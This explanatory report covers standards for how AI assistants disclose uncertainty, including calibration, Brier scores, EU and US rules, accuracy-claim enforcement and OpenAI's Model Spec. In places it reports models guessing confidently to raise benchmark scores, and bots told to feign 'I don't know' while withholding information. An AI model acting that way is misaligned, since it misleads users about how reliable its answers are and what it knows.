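# Standards for how AI systems disclose uncertainty in their answers

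## What does it mean for an AI system to disclose uncertainty?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary prose, and their wrong answers usually read just like their right ones. Disclosing uncertainty means giving users a way to judge how likely an answer is to be wrong, which can be anything from small print under the chat box to a percentage beside each reply. As of December 2026, no binding general standard specifies what developers must provide. Whether there should be one, and whether regulators or developers should write it, depends first on what a disclosure can contain.

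### Three kinds of disclosure

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots), was repeatedly asked, "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" It answered "The Gangster" every time. The correct answer is *The Kentuckian*.

A **blanket notice** is a warning, the same for every answer, that the system can be wrong. In January 2025 Gemini's opening screen included the line "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", which Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* reproduces as a design example. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* gives a more detailed warning that Claude may be out of date on current events and may produce quotations that have no basis, and that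 users should not treat it as their only source. Users learn from such a notice that errors are possible, and no result, good or bad, could prove it false. But the same notice would appear under the wrong answer about Matthau and a correct answer about the capital of France, so it doesn't help users decide which of the two to check.

A **performance record** is a set of published figures on how often a system is right, by task or subject. Some records come from outside testers, such as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers factual questions in business, health, law, software engineering and other fields. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 68%. Developers also publish records. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its twin, Mythos 5.1, the new model declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives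 both more correct and more incorrect answers. Such a record helps users decide which system to choose and which subjects to be wary of, but it doesn't show how uncertain the system is about a particular answer.

Such figures also need careful reading. Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including those where the model declined to answer. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 36, its hallucination rate is 4 in 40, or 10%, but only 4 of the 64 answers a user would see are wrong, about 6%. The choice of questions matters as much. When the tester dropped questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, though the models had not changed.

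**Answer-level confidence** is a statement, in words or numbers, of how likely a particular answer is to be correct, such as "The Gangster, but I'm not sure" or "The Gangster (35%)". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that shows a score next to its answers to flag likely mistakes. **Abstention**, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", is the crudest version because it has only two settings. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review that asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

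Of the three, only answer-level confidence can show users which answer needs checking. But a user who sees only "35%" doesn't learn why the answer is in doubt or whether the figure is reliable.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The reason for the uncertainty affects what the user should do next. If the fact was rare or absent in the system's training data, the remedy is to look it up. Sometimes the system's knowledge was once right but is now out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026 with a knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end) of June 2026, so without a web search it could easily miss an actor's latest film. The question may also be ambiguous. As Taparia and colleagues note, "first movie" might mean Matthau's first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen, so it is useful for the system to ask which the user means. Other questions concern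 an outcome nobody can yet know. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) uses tomorrow's temperature as its example. A probability is a good answer to such a question, because more searching may improve a forecast but cannot make it certain.

Language models also have their own source of uncertainty, because they usually choose each next word partly at random. Asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoon, Gemma 3 27B consistently gave the correct name when it always chose the most likely word, but sometimes gave a wrong one when it chose partly at random.

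Statisticians traditionally divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing would reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division doesn't work for chat assistants, and that its definitions conflict even in toy cases. Suppose a system must predict a yes-or-no event, and its training has ruled out every hypothesis except "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement among the remaining hypotheses would put it at the maximum, while those who measure it by how many hypotheses remain would put it near zero. The boundary also moves in conversation, because an ambiguity that looks irreducible disappears once the assistant asks a question. The four everyday sources of uncertainty are a safer guide for a disclosure standard, because each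 points to something the user or the assistant can do.

Assistants can mistake their own limits for a problem with the question. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions, some unanswerable as posed and some merely hard. A model could answer, call the question defective or admit its own limits. On questions that called for knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at spotting defective questions and 29 at recognizing its own failures. Extended reasoning could make this worse. When one large Qwen model reasoned at length about mathematics, its accuracy stayed around 80%, but its score for recognizing its own limits fell from 84.8 to zero. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that earlier models also tended to call the query ambiguous and seldom admitted a lack of ability. These models are older than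 the best of late 2026, so the scores may be out of date. The direction of the error still matters because a user who reads "your question is unclear" may rephrase a question that was fine.

Missing knowledge also seems to be the hardest source of uncertainty to detect from outside. Taparia and colleagues varied one thing at a time and measured how much the meaning of the answers changed. They tested how well each kind of variation identified Gemma 3 27B's wrong quiz answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Variation across paraphrases of a question scored 0.761. Disagreement among five separately tuned copies of the model, their stand-in for gaps in knowledge, scored 0.498, probably because the copies share the same gaps. Rudner and Toner warn that several models can agree on the same wrong answer.

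### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Answer-level confidence also leaves open whether the stated number is reliable. Checking this requires comparing confidence with accuracy over many answers. A single wrong answer given at 90% confidence doesn't show that the number is unreliable, because one in ten such answers should be wrong.

**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When an assistant is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. **Resolution** is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The **Brier score** reflects both. Brier devised it at the US Weather Bureau for rain forecasts (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). Its usual modern form is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each answer is right and the outcome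 (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and an assistant that puts 50% on everything scores 0.25.

Suppose two assistants answer the same ten questions, and both get the same seven right. Assistant A states 70% confidence in every answer. Assistant B states 90% confidence in the seven right answers and 20% in the three wrong ones.

| | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | Total | Brier score |
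|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 7 × (0.7 − 1)² = 0.63 | 3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 1.47 | 2.10 | 0.21 |
| Assistant B | 7 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.07 | 3 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.019 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but a user would want Assistant B, whose score is eleven times better. B is miscalibrated because its 90% answers were all right and its 20% answers were all wrong. Even so, a user who looks up every answer below 50% will look up three of B's answers and catch all three errors. A gives all ten answers the same confidence, so the user can only look up all of them or none. Brier had the same case in his own ten forecasts, where it rained three times. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would score 0.42 on his original scale, which is double the modern score of 0.21 because it counts rain and no rain separately.

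A short piece of algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, shows where the difference arises. Group the answers by stated confidence. If a group has stated confidence p and a share q of it is right, its average squared gap is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Adding up the groups and rearranging gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

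Calibration error is the average of (p − q)² over all answers. Meteorologists confusingly call it "reliability", even though lower values are better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Base uncertainty is the overall share right times the overall share wrong, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both assistants. Calibration error minus resolution plus base uncertainty is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for A and 0.019 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.019 for B. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits the three-part split to Murphy in 1973.

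No real assistant sorts its answers as cleanly as B. If B instead got six of its seven 90% answers and one of its three 20% answers right, its Brier score would rise to 0.159, still clearly better than A's.

Publishing scores gives developers a reason to game them, and whether gaming improves a score depends on the scoring method. Under a **proper scoring rule**, reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls the rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper because, if the true chance is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the penalty were instead the absolute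 gap between the report and the outcome, it would average 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so a developer would score best by having its assistant exaggerate its confidence.

The contrast between A and B appears in real data. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several ways of attaching confidence to the answers of a small open model. The model answered about four in five questions correctly, and nearly all the questions were about a supplied passage. The model's ratings of its own answers were off by only 7 percentage points on average, but they took just eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, and a 50% cut-off accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state was off by 22 points but was far better at separating correct answers from incorrect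 ones. The answers it scored above 50% were right 95% of the time and included 76% of all the correct answers.

The two methods had almost the same Brier scores, 0.15 and 0.16, and a constant guess at the model's overall accuracy would also have scored 0.16. A single Brier score can therefore hide the difference too, so published records should report calibration and resolution separately. Poor calibration is easier to fix. After seeing the results, an engineer can relabel each stated 60% as, say, 80%, but as Alves and Vermeersch point out, relabeling that keeps the answers in the same order cannot improve how well that order separates right answers from wrong ones.

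Good test results may not hold for the questions users ask. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, stress that calibration belongs to a system together with a set of questions. Suppose Assistant A answered all five film questions correctly but only two of the five tax questions. Its 70% confidence would match its overall accuracy but be far too high for tax questions, where it was right 40% of the time. The difficulty of the questions also affects the Brier score. An assistant that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer scores 0.0475, far better than A, even though it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of cases.

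### Wording, duty and checking

A standard can fix the wording of a disclosure, for instance by defining "probably" as 70% to 90%. It can require developers to disclose uncertainty to users. Or it can provide for someone to compare past statements of confidence with what turned out to be true and publish the result.

A standard for disclosing uncertainty can include a duty to disclose, an agreed vocabulary, and checks of stated confidence against results, but any of these can exist without the others. A developer that must disclose uncertainty but can choose its own words can comply with a blanket notice. If nobody checks how an agreed vocabulary is used, a system can say "very likely" about answers that are right half the time. If disclosure is voluntary, checks cover only the developers that choose to state confidence. Checking also depends on the source of the uncertainty. A grader can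 mark an answer about a film credit today, but can mark a forecast only after the event, and an answer to an ambiguous question only after someone settles what the question meant.

Weather services, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and drug regulators are useful examples because each does a different part of disclosing uncertainty well. Weather services routinely check their probability forecasts against the weather that followed. The IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments, ties words such as "likely" to published ranges of probability. Drug regulators require manufacturers to disclose known risks on the label.

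## What must AI developers disclose now, and what have they promised?

Few laws require developers of AI assistants to disclose how often their systems are wrong. The EU will require accuracy figures for AI in certain sensitive uses, and a US rule has required them for some medical software. Consumer-protection authorities can act against false figures. But what ChatGPT or Claude users learn about a doubtful answer depends mostly on rules that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for their own models and can change at any time.

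### Accuracy figures required by law

The accuracy duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires such a system to reach a level of accuracy appropriate to its purpose. Its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that can be expected in use, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

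The provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to give employers instructions that include an accuracy figure and a warning if the ranking works less well for some groups, such as people with foreign qualifications. Applicants would not receive these instructions. Employers would get only a record of the software's performance, with no indication of which rankings are doubtful.

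The Act gives providers considerable freedom to choose the metric, and the choice can make a poor system look good. If 5% of students cheat in an exam, monitoring software that never flags anyone is 95% accurate. Article 15 directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are working on technical standards to accompany the Act. Delays to those standards were one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. The starting date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

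Most chatbot answers will remain outside these duties even then, because the high-risk category depends on a system's intended use. The list of sensitive uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts, but not general assistance such as explaining a tax form or naming an actor's first film. If another company builds the same model into software that ranks applicants, that company takes on a provider's duties. For ordinary chatbots, the Act requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and developers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the models. Neither duty gives users a way to judge an answer. New York lawmakers passed a bill requiring a simple notice, but the governor vetoed it.

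The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote a more specific disclosure rule for predictive tools supplied with electronic health record systems, such as a score for a patient's risk of sepsis. The rule, known as HTI-1 and finalized in December 2023, required developers of HHS-certified record systems to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, and measures of how valid and fair its predictions are. The rule treats results on data from the same source as the training data separately from results on outside data, which helps a hospital see whether anyone has tested the tool on patients other than those it was developed on.

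These disclosures were for the clinicians and hospitals using the tool, so they reached people closer to the decision than instructions to an employer would, but they were still performance records. Developers had to comply from January 1, 2025. That December, HHS proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the disclosure requirements for predictive tools as part of a wider cut in certification rules. Even before that proposal, HTI-1 did not cover general chatbots that doctors opened in a separate browser window.

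### Accuracy claims and deception law

A company that chooses to publish an accuracy figure has to be able to support it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's deceptive trade practices law and alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without a fine. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a measure again, it must explain what the measure means and how it is calculated, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

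If a tester finds no severe errors in n summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a rate like the one Pieces advertised, less than 1 in 100,000, a tester would therefore need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. A company can also lower its reported rate by counting fewer mistakes as severe.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content. According to the FTC, the underlying model was built to classify academic writing, but Workado marketed the tool for blog posts and other everyday text. The case illustrates why an accuracy figure needs to name the kind of material it applies to. The FTC's final order, from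 August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without reliable evidence.

In both cases the authorities had a published number to challenge, but a company that displays only "AI can make mistakes" gives them much less to dispute. Deception law therefore helps deter companies from publishing misleading performance records, but it also gives cautious companies a reason not to publish any. The law could also apply to the confidence an assistant states in individual answers. If a company advertised that answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, an authority could test that claim much more easily than an assistant's "I think".

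### Technical standards

Standards bodies have begun to address uncertainty more directly, though their documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In 2024, DIN, the German standards institute, published DIN SPEC 92005, which offers common terms and guidance for developing and using uncertainty quantification in machine learning. These methods estimate how uncertain a model's outputs are. A DIN SPEC comes from a temporary consortium and needs less agreement than a full DIN standard.

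A joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, is preparing a related document, ISO/IEC TS 25223, with guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems. It is a technical specification (TS), which these bodies use when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard.

Both documents focus more on producing estimates than on showing them to the public. An engineer could attach a well-tested confidence score to every answer but use it only internally, for example to decide when the assistant should search the web. The classifier that Alves and Vermeersch applied to a model's internal state produces such a score. Users would benefit if the score led to better answers, but they would still not know which answers to check.

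The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting a text on how to document AI models and datasets. It is one of NIST's "zero drafts", preliminary texts that the agency develops with public comment and then passes to standards bodies as a starting point. A common format for documentation could make performance records easier to compare, especially if developers had to describe their test questions and count declined answers in the same way. However, few chatbot users read documentation, so the information would not reach most of them.

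### What OpenAI asks of its models

The most detailed public rules on how an assistant should express doubt are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The edition of October 27, 2025 has a section headed "Express uncertainty". Its rule of thumb is that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The assistant should be more explicit the more uncertain it is and the more harm a wrong answer could cause.

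This is a sensible test, and a blanket notice would fail it. A small doubt about the dose of a medicine can matter more than a large doubt about a film credit. But the test requires the assistant to judge both its own reliability and the user's situation, such as whether someone asking for a drug's maximum dose is just curious or about to take it.

OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty: limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, questions with no definite answer, and predictions. The list is close to the four everyday sources of uncertainty. Where the cause is relevant, the assistant can mention it with a phrase such as "If my information is up to date". To do this, it must be able to identify the cause. The models that Ren and colleagues tested often could not do so when the cause was their own lack of knowledge.

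The assistant should also try to resolve its uncertainty before reporting it. In one example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The good response searches the web and gives a recent estimate of about 6.97 million, citing the source. The bad response gives the 2022 census figure of 6.1 million as current. Hedging that figure would have improved the response, but less than searching for a newer one.

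#### The ranking of outcomes

OpenAI ranks five possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order alone doesn't determine when an assistant should hedge. That depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

Suppose the five outcomes are scored as follows: 2 points for a confident right answer, 1 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −2 for a confident wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, a confident answer scores 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 points on average. A hedged answer scores half that, 2p − 1, and no answer scores 0. The assistant therefore does best by answering confidently when p is above 50% and by not answering when p is below 50%. Hedging is never the best choice, even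 though the scores follow OpenAI's published ranking.

The result changes if the penalty for confident errors is larger. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points, a confident answer earns 12p − 10 on average, and hedging is the best choice when the chance of being right is between 50% and 90%. The Brier score gives a similar pattern. The table treats a confident answer as a statement of 95% confidence, a hedged answer as 70% and no answer as 50%. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

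| Outcome | Points in equal steps | Points with costly confident errors | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 2 | 2 | 0.0025 |
| Hedged right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | −10 | 0.9025 |
| When hedging is best | Never | 50% to 90% chance of being right | 60% to 82.5% chance of being right |

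All three columns rank the outcomes in OpenAI's order, but they imply quite different behavior for an assistant that is 80% sure. The instruction to take more care when stakes are high suggests that OpenAI has something like the costly-error column in mind, with a larger penalty for a wrong answer about a medicine than about a film. A developer that wanted others to check its assistant's behavior would have to publish the penalties, or at least the confidence level below which the assistant should hedge.

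OpenAI's examples don't supply such a level. In one, the user poses a difficult competition math problem. A correct solution complies with the rules. An admission that the assistant could not solve the problem has "minor issues", and so does a flawed solution that points out a doubtful assumption. The ranking places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer, but this example grades them the same.

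#### The default against percentages

OpenAI says the assistant should express uncertainty in conversational language by default, and give percentages or confidence intervals only when a user or developer explicitly asks for them. When the assistant has no leading guess, OpenAI suggests phrases such as "I don't know" and "I'm not sure". When it has a leading guess with a "decent likelihood of being wrong", OpenAI suggests "I think", "I believe" and "It might be".

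This default to words over percentages is defensible. A percentage beside every sentence would make ordinary conversation tiresome, and "83%" looks like a measurement even when the model has more or less made it up. But OpenAI doesn't say what range of probability any of its phrases covers, so there is nothing precise enough to check for calibration. An assistant follows the guidance if its answers that begin with "I think" are right 85% of the time, and arguably also if they are right only 55% of the time.

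Being able to ask for a number helps users who know they can and think to do so. People who already suspect an error are the most likely to ask, while someone who has just read a fluent wrong answer may see no reason to. The default therefore matters most for users who are least aware that an answer may be wrong.

#### How firm the promise is

Each instruction in the Model Spec has a level of authority, and "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the weakest kind. Context can override a guideline without an explicit instruction, so a company that sets up a customer-service bot to give short, decisive answers might unintentionally stop it from expressing uncertainty.

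A stronger rule, "Do not lie", requires the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding also counts as lying. Only an explicit instruction can override this rule, so even when asked to be brief, the assistant should mention a doubt serious enough to change a decision, though the model must judge which caveats are material and which are stylistic.

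Companies that build on OpenAI's models can also tell them to feign uncertainty. In one example, a company tells its bot, Fred, to conceal that it runs on GPT-4 and to say that it doesn't know. When a user asks, the bot replies that it's not sure, and OpenAI marks the reply as compliant. In another, a user tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, and the compliant reply is that the assistant isn't aware of any such use. There are good reasons not to help the second user, but "I don't know" can mean that the assistant lacks the information or that it is withholding it, so anyone who counts such replies as honest abstentions will sometimes be wrong. A disclosure standard could avoid this confusion by requiring assistants to say when they are refusing, but OpenAI deliberately avoids that in the weapons case because a refusal could confirm the user's guess.

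OpenAI has revised its Model Spec at least three times since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update in December 2025, mainly about teenagers, and one on August 18, 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false premises in a question. The third update, on October 29, 2026, reorganized the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The same update retired most of the detailed guidance on style. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, lists no further revision up to November 24.

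The ranking and the default against percentages therefore come from an edition that is no longer in force, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. For uncertainty, the difficult cases are those where an assistant is moderately sure, perhaps 70%, and both a plain answer and a hedge seem defensible.

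In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to be open about its confidence and reasoning. Calibration can be measured, so in principle this is a clearer promise than a list of suitable phrases. But the constitution sets no calibration target or acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy, and it defines no scale of words for expressing confidence. The difference from OpenAI's approach also reflects how the two companies write their rules. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Other developers are also writing such documents, including Microsoft, which published its own in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

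### How OpenAI tests compliance

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and in March 2026 it published a test of how closely they do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the document. OpenAI's researchers wrote the conversations with the help of AI models, and at least one researcher reviewed each. Each conversation comes with a short note on what counts as compliance. For example, if a developer has told a bot to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the bot complies by writing one.

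The tested model responds to the conversation, and GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, grades the response using the Model Spec, the conversation and the note. It scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. To check the notes, the researchers also wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and looked into cases where the grader's scores did not match the labels.

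| Model | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score and was also the grader. This doesn't prove favoritism, but a model may miss errors that come from its own misreading of the rules. Its lead is also small. With 596 conversations, sampling alone gives a score of 87% a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the gap between 87% and 89% means little. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight conversations by their importance or by how often such situations arise. The test covers everyday text conversations and leaves out images, agents and deliberate attempts to trick the model. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series and revised the rules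 twice, so the figures describe older models under older rules.

None of these percentages measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An 87% compliance rate means that the grader approved 87% of the responses, on subjects ranging from tone to safety, not that 87% of the answers were correct. The test also averages fewer than three conversations per point, which is far too few to measure how a model expresses uncertainty.

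More conversations of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the grader judges one response at a time. Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 hard questions and begin every answer with "I think", but one is right 80 times and the other 30 times. A grader that checks whether each response expresses suitable doubt could give both full marks. To tell them apart, a tester would need to know how often each assistant's "I think" answers were right, and how often answers with that label were supposed to be right.

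*SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules. It used each developer's models to judge that developer's other models, on the principle that a company's products should at least satisfy its rules according to its own models. Even by this lenient standard, the study found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Like OpenAI's test, it measures whether behavior fits a written rule. If the rule doesn't tie words to probabilities, a perfect score doesn't measure calibration.

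### The decline of medical disclaimers

Voluntary disclosures can also disappear. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often successive generations of AI models included a disclaimer when given medical questions or medical images, such as mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. A disclaimer might say that the system is not a doctor or cannot replace professional advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

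The drop in disclaimers matters less if most of them were routine. "I am not a doctor" works much like a blanket notice, and a user who sees it every day may stop reading it. Models also became more accurate over the period, but that would justify dropping warnings only from answers that had become reliable. A fall to about 1% suggests that the models dropped them from almost all answers. The study did not measure whether other expressions of doubt, such as "this could also be an infection", replaced the disclaimers.

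Developers have commercial reasons to cut caveats, since users find them annoying. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, its release notes described a reduction in "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" as an improvement. Removing needless caveats and needless certainty would improve answers, but to show that it had done this, OpenAI would have to report how often the answers that lost a caveat were wrong, and the release notes don't include that figure.

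## How well does an AI system's stated confidence match its accuracy?

When researchers ask AI models how confident they are, the models give percentages that are somewhat informative but often too high, especially on hard questions. In everyday use, a model that doesn't know an answer often guesses without mentioning any doubt.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model. The researchers asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute such guesses to the two main stages of training.

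In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the collection is true. Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can take the test if the tester counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The proof shows that, apart from small corrections,

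share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of mistakes when sorting.

Birthdays show where the factor of two comes from. If the training text doesn't reveal a person's birthday, the model can do no better than a coin flip at sorting true claims about it from false ones, so it is wrong half the time. When the model writes a date itself, it has to pick one of 365, so it is almost always wrong, or about twice as often.

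The result assumes that the model's probabilities for pieces of text roughly match how often such text occurs. This form of calibration concerns the text a model produces, not the confidence it states. Pretraining pushes models toward this match. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors but would be useless at predicting text.

For facts with no pattern behind them, the proof puts the minimum error rate at the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is also about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the training text. Einstein's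 birthday appears so often that models rarely get it wrong. But rarity doesn't explain every error. Models are notorious for inventing book and article references, although most real publications are mentioned in several places.

Developers then train the model further, and this second stage could teach it to decline when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, stresses that hallucinations are therefore avoidable. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages them from declining. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way.

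On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy places it higher. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declines often and makes far fewer errors.

The argument about incentives proves that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's overconfidence comes from developers pursuing those scores.

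### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The average score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is above the threshold, t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Under ordinary grading, the model that is 70% sure would gain 0.7 points on average.

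The threshold specifies how bad a wrong answer is, which OpenAI's ranking of outcomes does not. Kalai and colleagues compare it to exams whose instructions state how many marks students will lose for a wrong answer.

One threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below that level, but a range of thresholds reveals much more. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and declining t, which creates the same incentives. A model with confidence p in an answer should give it at every threshold below p and decline at every threshold above p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

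(1 + y − (p − y)²)/2,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier penalty. A tester could therefore check a model's confidence without ever asking for a percentage, provided that the model follows the rule.

#### Do models follow it?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA. It also tests a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree.

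| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

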